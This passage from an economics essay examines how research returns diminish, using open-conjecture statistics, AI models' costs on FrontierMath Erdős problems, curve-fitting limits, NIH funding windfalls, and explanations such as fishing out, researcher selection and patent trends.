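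Measuring effort also resolves a puzzle about old conjectures that Lipton (2019) raises in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*. One version of the "doomsday argument" gives something encountered at a random point in its lifetime a 75 percent chance of lasting at least a third as long again. A conjecture that has been open for 300 years would then have a 75 percent chance of staying open for another century. If it instead had a 1 percent chance of being solved each year, its chance of staying open that long would be only 37 percent. Lipton finds that the two rules begin to conflict when a conjecture is 87 years old, and that the gap widens with age.

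When people apply the doomsday argument to humanity, they often count human lives instead of years to allow for population growth, and for conjectures we can similarly count effort. If the effort needed to solve a conjecture follows a Pareto distribution with k = 1, an open conjecture has a 75 percent chance of withstanding a third more effort than it has already received, as the doomsday argument predicts. When effort grows by 2 percent a year, that extra third takes only 14 years, whatever the conjecture's age, so the yearly chance of a solution stays at 2 percent. The doomsday rule can therefore hold for effort while the chance of a solution stays the same from year to year.

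### An even spread of difficulties

If the difficulties of conjectures are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, and effort grows exponentially, the share still unsolved falls in a straight line to zero. The table compares this line with the exponential curve. In both cases, half the conjectures are solved after 117 years and effort grows by 2 percent a year, so under the even spread the hardest conjecture takes about 100 times as much effort as the easiest.

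| Years since statement | Share still open, Pareto difficulties | Share still open, even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74% | 79% |
| 100 | 55% | 57% |
| 150 | 41% | 36% |
| 200 | 31% | 15% |
| 300 | 17% | 0% |

The curves stay within about five percentage points of each other for the first 150 years, so they can hardly be distinguished over that period with only a few dozen solved conjectures. They differ clearly after 200 years, and the exponential fits better there because some conjectures have stayed open much longer. But the assumption that effort grew steadily is least believable for the conjectures that stayed open longest. Lipton mentions the honeycomb conjecture, which says that hexagons are the most economical way to divide a surface into equal areas. A written record of it dates from 36 BC, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. If effort had grown by 2 percent a year between those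 dates, it would have risen by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. There must have been almost no work on the conjecture for most of those 2,000 years, so the time it took to prove doesn't show that it was thousands of times harder than others.

A broader spread of difficulties would also keep the straight line above zero for longer. If the hardest conjecture takes a million times as much effort as the easiest, the line reaches zero after about 690 years. Half the conjectures would then still be open after 345 years, so the line falls much more slowly than Bergal's curve. But a list biased towards solved conjectures could make that curve too steep.

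### Attempts with a recorded cost

The mathematician Terence Tao has made the same objection to calendar time about the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's view that these problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that many of the easier ones never received serious study. A problem that stayed open for 50 years may therefore have received very little work. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that AI tools had helped to solve around 100 Erdős problems by February 2026, at first by finding existing solutions in the literature, so some of the problems had already been solved.

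Researchers can directly record the effort that AI systems spend on a conjecture. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test for the research organisation Epoch AI that gave five AI models the same 68 open conjectures. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician and not the economist behind the productivity studies, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from a pool of 652 unsolved problems out of 1,217 (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean so that a computer could check it.

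GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, settled two of the 68 conjectures, at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. The official run cost roughly $20,000.

The cost of each solution gives some idea of what difficulty means for a single problem:

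| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

One attempt at problem 74 cost almost six times as much as another by the same model, so a problem doesn't have one fixed difficulty. If every dollar bought the same small chance of success, the standard deviation of the costs would be about as large as their average. It is only about half the average for problem 74 and a fifth for problem 126, so a solution seems to take some minimum amount of work, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, although part of that minimum is the work of writing a proof in Lean. For another Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code.

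The failures are more informative about how much the problems vary in difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the conjectures that Astra never settled. At the official run's success rate of 3 percent per attempt, about five should have succeeded, and the chance of none succeeding would have been 0.6 percent. The difficulties must therefore vary widely, with a few conjectures within Astra's reach every time and most probably far beyond it.

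A problem's age was a poor guide to how hard it was. Problem 1, which concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture in 27 hours for $405, less than it spent on problem 571.

### Do solutions rise with the logarithm of compute?

Adamczewski and Bloom observe that spending more produces more solutions, but they leave the shape of the relation to future work. A pricing error in the official run gives a little more information. Epoch's software calculated Astra's costs using the prices of an older model, but Astra cost about twice as much. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost at least $545. In the extra time, Astra disproved problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the official score because it exceeded the budget.

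| Spending per attempt | Problems settled, official run | Problems settled in any attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 | 0 | 1 |
| Up to $150 | 0 | 1 |
| Up to $300 | 2 | 2 |
| Up to $545 | 3 | 4 |
| Up to $1,400 | not tested | 5 |

The table is consistent with logarithmic growth, but five solutions are too few to provide much evidence against it. The last column also combines different numbers of attempts per problem, and only some of those attempts had budgets above $545.

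Repeated attempts at the same budget may eventually stop helping. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of an older model, GPT-5, on an earlier set of problems. The results ruled out the possibility that GPT-5 would solve many more problems with 100 more chances. A bounded curve may therefore describe repeated attempts by one model better than a logarithm does.

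Better models can raise that ceiling quickly. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's 6 October release. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the results came from one AI agent and one prompt. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that much computing at $100 to $1,000.

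These figures are hard to explain by spending alone. If each doubling of Astra's budget settled two more of the 68 conjectures, going from 2 to 17 would take about 180 times the budget, or more than $50,000 per attempt. OpenAI's model apparently achieved much of this gain for an amount closer to Epoch's $300. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI's model, because not all of its results needed a proof in Lean and the three-hour average covers only successes. Even so, most of the improvement seems to have come from the research and training that produced the model, which the cost of running it doesn't include.

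The release also shows that assuming a constant yearly chance of solving a conjecture can fail badly when effort changes suddenly. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 6 percent of the 4,000 it tried. At Bergal's rate, mathematicians would need about ten years to settle 6 percent of a list of conjectures. The claims are provisional, since only 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs.

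Success rates from different collections can't supply the missing curve, because they depend heavily on which problems people choose. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reports that a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed a success rate of only 1 to 2 percent in January 2026, mostly on easier problems. OpenAI's own rate was about 9 percent in October if partial solutions count, but Leech and colleagues note that the company had earlier announced 45 percent.

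The cost of each result would be more useful. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, reportedly used many agents and millions of dollars of computing power. That is thousands of times the estimated cost of an average result in the October release, so the costs of the problems AI has reportedly solved already span several orders of magnitude. Counting the problems in each cost range would test Cotton-Barratt's assumption directly, provided the cost of failed attempts was included. However, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI didn't publish the computing time for individual problems.

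## Can the data tell a logarithmic curve from other curves?

In most of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, research effort doubled between two and five times. For example, publications on heart disease doubled about 2.4 times, and chip research doubled 4.2 times. Over a range this short, a logarithm and a weak power law are nearly the same curve, so even accurate data may not be enough to tell them apart.

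### A power law that looks like a logarithm

Suppose that progress in some field is exactly R^0.2, where R is cumulative effort. Each doubling of R multiplies progress by about 1.15, so over four doublings it goes from 1 to 1.15, 1.32, 1.52 and 1.74. Under a logarithmic law, progress would rise by the same amount with each doubling. The best-fitting logarithmic curve starts at 0.98, adds 0.185 per doubling, and is within 0.03 of all five values.

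Extrapolating this fit would badly underestimate the field's future progress. After ten more doublings, progress would be about 7.0, but the logarithmic line predicts 3.6. The error in the marginal return is proportionally larger, since the following doubling would add 1.04 and the line predicts 0.185.

Whether researchers notice the mistake depends on how accurately they can measure progress. In the table, progress is measured once per doubling, with an independent random error each time. The last column shows how large the standard deviation of that error can be before the bend in the data falls below twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. With larger errors, researchers could easily mistake the power law for a logarithm.

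| Doublings observed | Largest gap between the power law and the best logarithmic fit | Error that would hide the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With four doublings, the threshold is about 3 percent of the total gain in progress. If the error is 0.1, a tenth of the starting level, it takes seven doublings to detect the power law, which is a century for a field whose effort grows by 5 percent a year. A square-root law would be easier to detect, since four doublings would be enough even with errors of 8 percent of the total gain.

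More frequent measurements help only if one year's error doesn't carry over to the next. Farmer and Lafond model the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with a trend, so each year's shock has a lasting effect. If research progress behaves like this, the power law would be detectable in a field with four doublings in 56 years only if the typical yearly shock were smaller than about 60 percent of the average yearly gain. American productivity seems more erratic than that. Erdil and colleagues note that it fell between 1976 and 1983, which would hardly ever happen with such small shocks.

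Incomplete records can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose progress is exactly logarithmic, but half the work done before the first measurement is missing from the records. Recorded effort goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, while true effort goes from 2 to 3, 5, 9 and 17. The four recorded doublings then account for 19, 24, 27 and 30 percent of the total gain. If progress were R^0.2 and the records were complete, the shares would be 20, 23, 26 and 30 percent. Hardly any real dataset is precise enough to distinguish these two cases, so an analyst who finds a weak power law may only be seeing the effect of a gap in the early records.

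### Two series that rise together

A good fit also wouldn't show that effort caused the progress. Two unrelated quantities that both grow steadily will fit a smooth curve when plotted against each other, as Sahal pointed out about production and costs.

The American productivity data are an extreme case, with a correlation of 0.974 between research input and total factor productivity (TFP) from 1948 to 2014. The two exponents in Jones's growth equation are λ, for research input, and β, for the growing difficulty of research. To estimate them separately, economists need years when research input was unusually high or low for the level of technology, and a correlation this high means there were very few.

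Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much the correlation reduces the effective sample size. If the correlation is ρ, n observations separate the two parameters only as well as n(1 − ρ²) observations would without the correlation. The 67 yearly observations are therefore equivalent to 67 × (1 − 0.974²), or about 3. Economists would need at least four even without any correlation, because the equation has three unknown constants and the size of the random fluctuations is a fourth unknown. If ρ had been 0.74, the effective sample would have been about 30.

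The correlation is much less of a problem for estimating r, the ratio of λ to β. TFP grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. But this calculation assumes that research drives productivity, and would give the same answer even if research had no effect.

Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation with random fluctuations included. Their best estimates were 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5, so r was about 0.25. When they repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six, the standard error of r was 0.056. An r of 0.25 means that each doubling of effort raises TFP by 19 percent, compared with 25 percent in Bloom and colleagues.

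Erdil and colleagues also compared the full equation with a version in which λ is zero, so that technology improves at the same rate however much research people do. The full equation did not fit significantly better (p = 0.13). They conclude that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research input affects productivity at all, and that anyone who believes it does must have independent reasons.

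The result undermines the inference that ideas became harder to find. If λ were zero, growth per researcher would fall whenever the country added researchers, however easy ideas were to find. The marginal return to research would then be zero, so it could not be falling as 1/R. Much of Bloom and colleagues' work still holds. Measured research input rose many times over without any lasting rise in productivity growth, and their estimate of r is reasonable for anyone who already accepts that λ is 1, or at least well above zero.

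However, a p-value of 0.13 is not evidence that research has no effect. With so little independent variation, even a strong effect could easily fail to reach significance. The best estimate of λ is higher than the 1 that Bloom and colleagues assumed, and the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the case studies. It seems especially relevant to chips, where assuming constant growth in density leaves no variation for research effort to explain.

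Estimates from other datasets don't settle the question. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of how new ideas depend on research input and on the existing stock of ideas. The exponent on research input, which corresponds to λ, ranges from 0.10 to 0.85. The exponent on the stock, which corresponds to 1 − β, ranges from 0.02 to 1.44, so β is between about 1 and −0.4. A negative β would mean that research gets easier as ideas accumulate. None of these values is close to the β of 3.1 in Bloom and colleagues. However, several of the studies counted patents, so part of the difference probably comes from how an idea is defined.

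### What should researchers measure?

Economists calculate TFP from figures for output, labour and capital, so errors in any of these affect it. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of TFP growth in China that begin in 1978. One is 3.6 percent a year and the other is about zero, largely because they use different figures for the country's output. Chinese research would seem to have had substantial returns under the first estimate and none under the second.

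The choice of unit can also determine the shape of the curve in advance. Erdil and colleagues recommend the growth equation for units in which exponential growth in effort should eventually produce exponential growth in output. The logarithm of output in such a unit must therefore grow logarithmically with effort in the long run. They converted the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish into software efficiency by counting every 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. Their finding that effort affects chess progress is a real result, but the logarithmic relation between effort and rating points comes from the conversion and the equation.

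The choice of whose effort to count can change the apparent shape of the curve as well as its steepness. The effort behind a chess program could include only the people who work on leading programs, or everyone in the world who researches game-playing software. The narrow count starts from a lower base, so it often grows much faster in a young field. In a field that starts with 10 people and grows by 20 percent a year, cumulative effort at first doubles in less than a year, but later doublings take almost four years. If the field made the same amount of progress every year, progress per doubling would more than quadruple, and returns would look far better than logarithmic. The same progress would look exactly logarithmic if measured against a broad count that had always grown by a constant percentage each year.

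A delay between research and its results matters little if effort grows steadily and the delay stays the same, but the delay may change. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traced grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the patents that cite the resulting papers. Of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985, only 20 percent had produced research that a patent cited within ten years. For grants from the early 1990s, the figure was heading towards 40 percent. If companies were using research sooner, output would have risen for a while even with no change in the returns to research. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the increase could also mean companies had begun to patent at an earlier stage.

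They also found that half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. Counting only the research aimed at a disease therefore omits some of the work behind progress against it, and also omits that research's benefits for other diseases. These errors may not cancel out, particularly in a small field that borrows heavily from larger ones. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases but didn't know how to add up the relevant research, which ranged from electric generators to light-emitting diodes.

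They reported only a few of the many cases they had considered. Choosing cases with good data is sensible, but it may favour fields that kept succeeding. Industries that improve for decades have reasons to keep consistent records, while fields that hit a ceiling tend to lose researchers and funding. The flat part of a bounded curve would then seldom appear in the data, because few researchers would have stayed to extend it.

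### Comparing the curves directly

One way to avoid choosing a curve in advance is to fit a formula that includes several of them:

B = k(R^a − 1)/a + c.

If a is positive, progress follows a power law with exponent a, apart from a constant. As a approaches zero, the formula becomes k log R + c. If a is negative, progress approaches a ceiling. An estimate of 0.2 for a with a standard error of 0.05 would be good evidence against the logarithm, while the same estimate with a standard error of 0.2 would be compatible with all three curves. The method requires a measure of total effort that includes the early years, since omitting early work can bend the curve in the same way as a positive a.

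The shape of the curve also depends on how researchers transform the output. If λ = 1 and the starting level is negligible, the growth equation makes technology, A, a power of cumulative effort. A measured quantity X then follows a power law if A = X, and grows logarithmically with cumulative effort if A = e^X. An analyst could fit both versions and check which makes the observed values of X more probable. Both probabilities must be for X itself, because transforming the output changes the scale on which the errors are measured.

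These probabilities, called likelihoods, can also be used to test whether effort matters. A p-value of 0.13 for the American productivity data means that the equation with research input makes the data only about three times as probable as the equation without it. For Stockfish, where the p-value was 0.004, the ratio is about 60. Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of chess progress, and the rate of testing didn't rise in step with that progress, so they could estimate λ and β separately.

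The method requires a realistic model of the random fluctuations as well as plenty of data. Erdil and colleagues found that seemingly small changes to that model substantially changed their estimates. Linear regression is simpler, but it uses the logarithm of the growth rate, so it fails if output ever falls, as American productivity did. With only one or two observations, researchers can only start from prior assumptions about the parameters and update them. This gives a range of estimates but barely tests whether the equation is right.

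A model can fit old data well and still predict new data badly, so another test is to fit it to part of the data and check its predictions against the rest. Erdil and colleagues did this with two models, fitting them to the first 80 percent of the Stockfish data. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model in which testing affected progress as under the one in which it didn't, which they call a slight advantage. They chose the 80 percent cut-off so that the first part would include a sudden improvement in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. With an earlier cut-off, the comparison would have depended mostly on which model happened to allow for large jumps.

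An analyst can detect the wrong curve sooner by checking its forecasts than by checking its fit, because the curves diverge outside the range of the data. In the worked example, the logarithmic line fitted to four doublings is too low by 0.21 at the sixth doubling and by 0.58 at the eighth. But forecasts also become less certain further from the data. If each measurement has an error of 0.1, the first gap is 1.3 times its standard error and the second is 2.6 times, so the analyst would still need about four more doublings to tell the curves apart.

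An analyst judging a failed forecast also needs to know how large an error to expect when the law is right. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this, and found that forecast errors for different technologies and time horizons followed the same distribution once rescaled. Forecasts at the longest horizons are the most informative but also the rarest. When Lafond and colleagues compared experience curves with steady exponential declines in cost, experience curves seemed slightly better at those horizons, but there were too few forecasts to put much weight on the difference.

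### What happens when funding changes for outside reasons?

A funding change unrelated to a field's prospects can break the link between research input and the general trend. The NIH's rules for choosing grants create such changes. Committees of scientists, each covering one scientific topic, rank the applications they receive. Each institute, which usually covers one group of diseases, then funds applications in order of their rank within their committee until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are often about equally good.

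Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off. They assumed that a research area, such as cell signalling in cancer, would on average win half of its applications in this group. For example, an area with five such applications for $2 million each would receive $5 million on average. If it wins three grants, it has a windfall of $1 million, and if it wins two, it has a shortfall of $1 million. Windfalls didn't predict an area's funding in the previous or following year, which suggests that they were close to random.

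Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate that an extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. The standard error was 1.4, so the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the 95 percent interval runs from about zero to 5.3. The estimate includes patents that don't cite NIH research, so it already accounts for any cuts companies made to their own research when public funding rose.

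Returns to a single year's funding might not have diminished at all. An average area received $41 million in a year and was associated with 25 patents, or about 6 per $10 million, which is more than twice what the extra $10 million seems to have produced. But the 25 patents include many that companies might have obtained without any NIH research. If we count only patents that cite NIH-funded papers, the average is 3.2 per $10 million and the estimated effect of an extra $10 million is 2.3. This difference is well within the margin of error.

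Neither figure identifies the curve, because a logarithm, a square root and a straight line can all have the same slope at one point and different slopes elsewhere. If an extra $10 million brings 2.7 patents in an area of average size, then in an area with a tenth as much accumulated research it should bring 27 under a logarithmic law, 8.5 under a square-root law and 2.7 under a linear law.

A later study considers a much larger change, a 40 percent cut to the NIH. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes how he, Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues identified the 40 percent of grants with the worst review scores between 1980 and 2007 and searched for drugs connected to them. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life changing medicines* (2025) reports that more than half of the drugs approved since 2000 were connected to research that such a cut would probably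 have eliminated.

This is good evidence that low-ranked grants are not useless, but it doesn't mean that half the drugs would be missing without them. A drug linked to just two randomly chosen grants would have a 64 percent chance of being linked to at least one in the bottom 40 percent. Some of the drugs linked to low-ranked grants would presumably have reached patients anyway, perhaps later. The study therefore gives less information about the slope than the windfalls do, even though it covers a wider range of funding.

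Clancy warns in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that results from one funding programme may not apply to research in general. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) instead examines major changes in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War, and tries to isolate those that other economic conditions didn't cause. In the December 2025 version, a change in non-defence funding that increased the government's stock of research by 1 percent raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent, but only after 8 to 15 years. The direct effect was about 0.11 percent, and part of the total came indirectly, through spending on schools, roads and other infrastructure. The results for defence research were inconclusive.

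This kind of independent evidence, which the American productivity data lack, suggests that λ is above zero, at least for civilian research. The long delay may help explain why yearly data show so little. Much of the variation came from NASA's budget, but when Fieldhouse and Mertens left NASA out, the effect was about the same size, though less certain. However, they estimated a single percentage effect for the whole period, which assumes a power law for productivity instead of testing it.

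To find the curve's shape, researchers would need to compare windfalls at different levels of accumulated effort. Comparing large research areas with small ones could mislead, because areas also differ in how readily their research leads to patents. Azoulay and colleagues found that 15 years after an award, patents had cited research from over 60 percent of grants for allergy and infectious diseases but only 20 percent of grants for mental health. A better test would follow the same area over time and check whether the effect of a windfall halves each time the area's cumulative funding doubles.

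## Why do returns to research diminish?

Even a precise measurement of how returns to research diminish wouldn't show why they diminish. The blog post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* compares research to a car that burns more fuel every year without accelerating any faster. Each extra unit of speed may take more fuel than the last, but the car could also be climbing a hill or have a worn engine. Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole fall in research productivity to β, which describes how much harder research gets as technology improves. The post argues that their data would look the same if researchers increasingly duplicated each other's work, or if culture and regulation slowed the adoption of new technology.

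Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence about the researchers and their inventions, as well as totals of effort and progress. The distinction matters for forecasts because some causes would disappear if a field stopped growing or if different people did the research.

### Fishing out

If researchers make the easiest discoveries first, the remaining ones are harder, and a newcomer with the same talent, training and equipment as an earlier researcher would achieve less. Historical records don't allow a direct test of this, because all three differ from one generation of researchers to the next.

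AI systems allow a closer test, since the same model can attempt many problems. GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures suggest that the problems vary widely in difficulty even for a single solver. The fishing-out explanation also requires people to have solved the easier problems first. They seem to have done so only roughly, since Astra cheaply disproved a conjecture that had been open since 1931.

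Returns could also diminish in every field but not in research as a whole, if scientists keep opening new fields. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found a surge of breakthrough patents around the personal computer and internet boom of the late 1980s and 1990s, followed by a steep fall and the start of a recovery. They suggest that a new technology brings a burst of ideas that levels off as the technology matures. They also cite Teng (2025), who found that drug researchers discovered new functional groups of molecules at a declining rate, but new drugs combining such groups made up for the decline. If this pattern is common, a narrowly defined field will show more sharply diminishing returns than a broad one.

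### The burden of knowledge

Later researchers may also achieve less because they have more to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth models) developed this explanation in a 2009 paper. He predicted that researchers would train for longer, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams, and he found all three trends among inventors. Fort and colleagues note, however, that he linked the rising age at first invention and the growth of teams to slower economic growth only through a model, and did not test the link with output data.

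These trends could have other causes. For example, teams might have grown because travel and communication became cheaper. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis (2016) studied a sudden expansion of knowledge in mathematics. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West, and much of their work became widely known there only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Teams then grew more in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong than in those where they had been weak. Cheaper communication would have affected both sets of subfields, so this is good evidence that having more to learn leads people to work together. It doesn't show that each mathematician achieved less, because the Soviet results also gave them new tools.

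A rough calculation suggests that longer training and larger teams can't explain the biggest falls in research productivity. If training grows from 5 to 10 years of a 40-year career, the time left for research falls by 14 percent. If the average discovery also takes four people instead of two, the number of discoveries per person halves. Together these changes reduce productivity by a factor of about 2.3, compared with the 18-fold fall for computer chips. The calculation leaves out ideas that narrow specialists might miss because they combine several fields, but that loss would have to be very large to account for the remainder.

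### Are newer researchers less able?

If the people best suited to research become researchers first, a growing profession has to recruit people who are less suited, and the average researcher produces less even if the problems are no harder. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates the size of this effect in the United States, where the number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017 and their share of the workforce rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

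Ekerdt and Wu had no direct measure of these researchers' ability, so they inferred it from pay. In their model, people differ in how much they gain from college, how good they are at research and how good they are at other graduate jobs, and they choose the path that suits them best. Ekerdt and Wu fitted the model to the share of people in each kind of work, the spread of their earnings and the earnings of those who changed jobs. Researchers who left research had been earning about 8 percent less than those who stayed. This suggests that people who barely prefer research to other work are less able than the average researcher.

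The fitted model implies that average research ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Almost all of the fall comes from the expansion of college, as the share of workers with a degree rose from about 10 to 37 percent. Graduates became less likely to go into research, which slightly raised the average ability of those who did.

Lower ability explains a larger share of the fall in research productivity if the number of researchers grew more slowly. If the number rose sixfold while technology improved at a constant rate, output per researcher fell sixfold, but output per unit of ability fell only about threefold. Lower ability then accounts for about 37 percent of the decline on a logarithmic scale. Ekerdt and Wu calculate returns using growth of 2.6 percent a year, which amounts to a rise of only a little over fourfold. At that growth rate, lower ability accounts for about 45 percent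 of the decline.

Correcting for ability in that calculation lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93. Each doubling of cumulative research, measured in units of ability, then multiplies the level of technology by about 2.1 instead of 1.5. Returns are still logarithmic if progress means percentage improvements, but the level of technology grows slightly faster than in proportion to effort. Ekerdt and Wu use the term "fishing out" only for a β above 1, where each unit of research adds less to technology in absolute terms than the last, so by their definition the correction removes fishing out altogether.

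Bloom and colleagues' estimates need a similar correction because they divide spending by the average graduate wage, which falling ability also holds down. A 49 percent fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year. The table subtracts this rate from several estimates of the decline in research productivity, on the simplifying assumption that ability fell equally fast in every field and period.

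| Case | Yearly fall in research productivity | Fall after correcting for ability | Share due to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, counting researchers | 2.6% | 1.4% | 45% |
| New drugs | 3.5% | 2.3% | 34% |
| US economy, spending divided by wages | about 5% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Chip density | 6.8% | 5.6% | 17% |

Selection therefore matters much less where research productivity fell fastest. For chips, the correction reduces the decline from 18-fold to about 11-fold, close to what Bloom and colleagues found when they assumed faster wage growth.

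The estimate of 49 percent depends heavily on the assumption that earnings became more unequal among graduates entirely because colleges took in people with a wider range of ability. Earnings also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less, so something else was probably widening the gaps too, which would make the true fall in ability smaller. Ekerdt and Wu reply that other influences could instead have narrowed the gaps among graduates. They also point out that their model gives nearly the same result as an earlier study of how falling ability affected the extra pay that graduates earn.

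The appendix to a later version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), provides more direct evidence. Scientists and engineers from a cohort first surveyed in 1997 scored lower on a US military aptitude test than those from a 1979 cohort, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also had about 43 percent fewer citations per patent than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could explain part of this citation gap, because newer inventors may take longer to learn their field. It would not explain the lower test scores.

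Unlike fishing out, selection stops reducing productivity once researchers' share of the workforce stops rising. It also affects averages more than individuals. Suppose the average researcher in a large field achieves a tenth as much as the average researcher in a small one, and lower ability explains 45 percent of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Someone who moves from the large field to the small one keeps their ability, so they should expect to achieve about 3.5 times as much, not ten times.

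### Are ideas or growth harder to find?

All these explanations assume that the average researcher has fewer ideas than in the past. Fort and colleagues tested this assumption by matching patents to almost all private US employers outside farming between 1977 and 2021. Research spending roughly tripled, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. They then tested separately whether research still leads to patents and whether patents still lead to growth.

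The number of patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times its initial level. Among publicly traded firms it fell, which helps explain why earlier studies, many of which covered only those firms, reached a different conclusion. Fort and colleagues also found that when a given firm doubled its research spending in the late 1970s, the increase was associated with about 20 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was about 39 percent. Returns within a firm were therefore still diminishing, but less sharply. These figures are correlations, and a promising new technology might lead a firm to increase both its research and its patenting.

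Fort and colleagues conclude that growth, rather than ideas, has become harder to find. They found that a firm's growth in patents predicted its growth in sales per worker about as well as before. But the growth in sales per worker that patents didn't explain was lower, especially after 2002. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, they called the evidence for this decline strong.

As with chips, this need not conflict with Bloom and colleagues, who divide the percentage growth rate, not the number of new ideas, by research input. Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas and 10 researchers, who find 50 more ideas in a year. Later it has 10,000 ideas and 60 researchers, who find 500 more in a year. New ideas per researcher have risen from 5 to 8.3, but the field still grows by 5 percent a year, so percentage growth per researcher is a sixth of what it was.

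In Jones's growth equation with λ = 1, β must be below 1 for the absolute gain in technology per unit of research to rise as technology improves. So if patents measure gains in technology, Fort and colleagues' results are consistent with a β between 0 and 1, but not with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for the US economy.

A patent may not represent the same amount of progress in 2010 as in 1980. Companies keep some inventions secret, and they might now patent smaller advances. Fort and colleagues therefore use two measures of patent quality. One counts citations from other firms' patents within five years. The other counts breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The telephone and the typewriter score highly on this measure, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2025). Citations per research dollar rose and then levelled off.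 Breakthroughs per dollar rose and then fell, but ended higher than they started. This is a weaker result than the threefold rise the essay reports from the 2025 version of the paper.

Neither measure fully answers the objection. Citations can increase simply because later patents cite more. The breakthrough measure subtracts each year's average novelty before selecting the top 5 percent of patents since 1836, so it can't detect a decline that affects all patents equally. The steady link between patents and growth is better evidence against the objection, because patents that contain less invention should predict less growth. However, Asterisk reports that the 2025 version also found a fall in the stock-market value of the average patent. The essay attributes this to markets that reward innovation less, but smaller inventions would also lower the average value.

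The stable total may also hide diminishing returns in particular fields. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s, while firms in areas such as software and data processing began producing many more. If inventors moved to new fields as the old ones became less productive, patents per dollar could keep rising across the economy even though progress in each field grew only logarithmically with cumulative effort.

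### Defensive research and slow adoption

Some research aims to protect what a company already has. Firms may accumulate overlapping patents to keep competitors out, so Fort and colleagues exclude citations that a firm makes to its own patents. The rise in citations from other firms suggests that patenting didn't become mostly defensive. Their finding that patents still predict a firm's growth is weaker evidence of this, because a patent that blocks a rival can raise its owner's sales without improving the technology.

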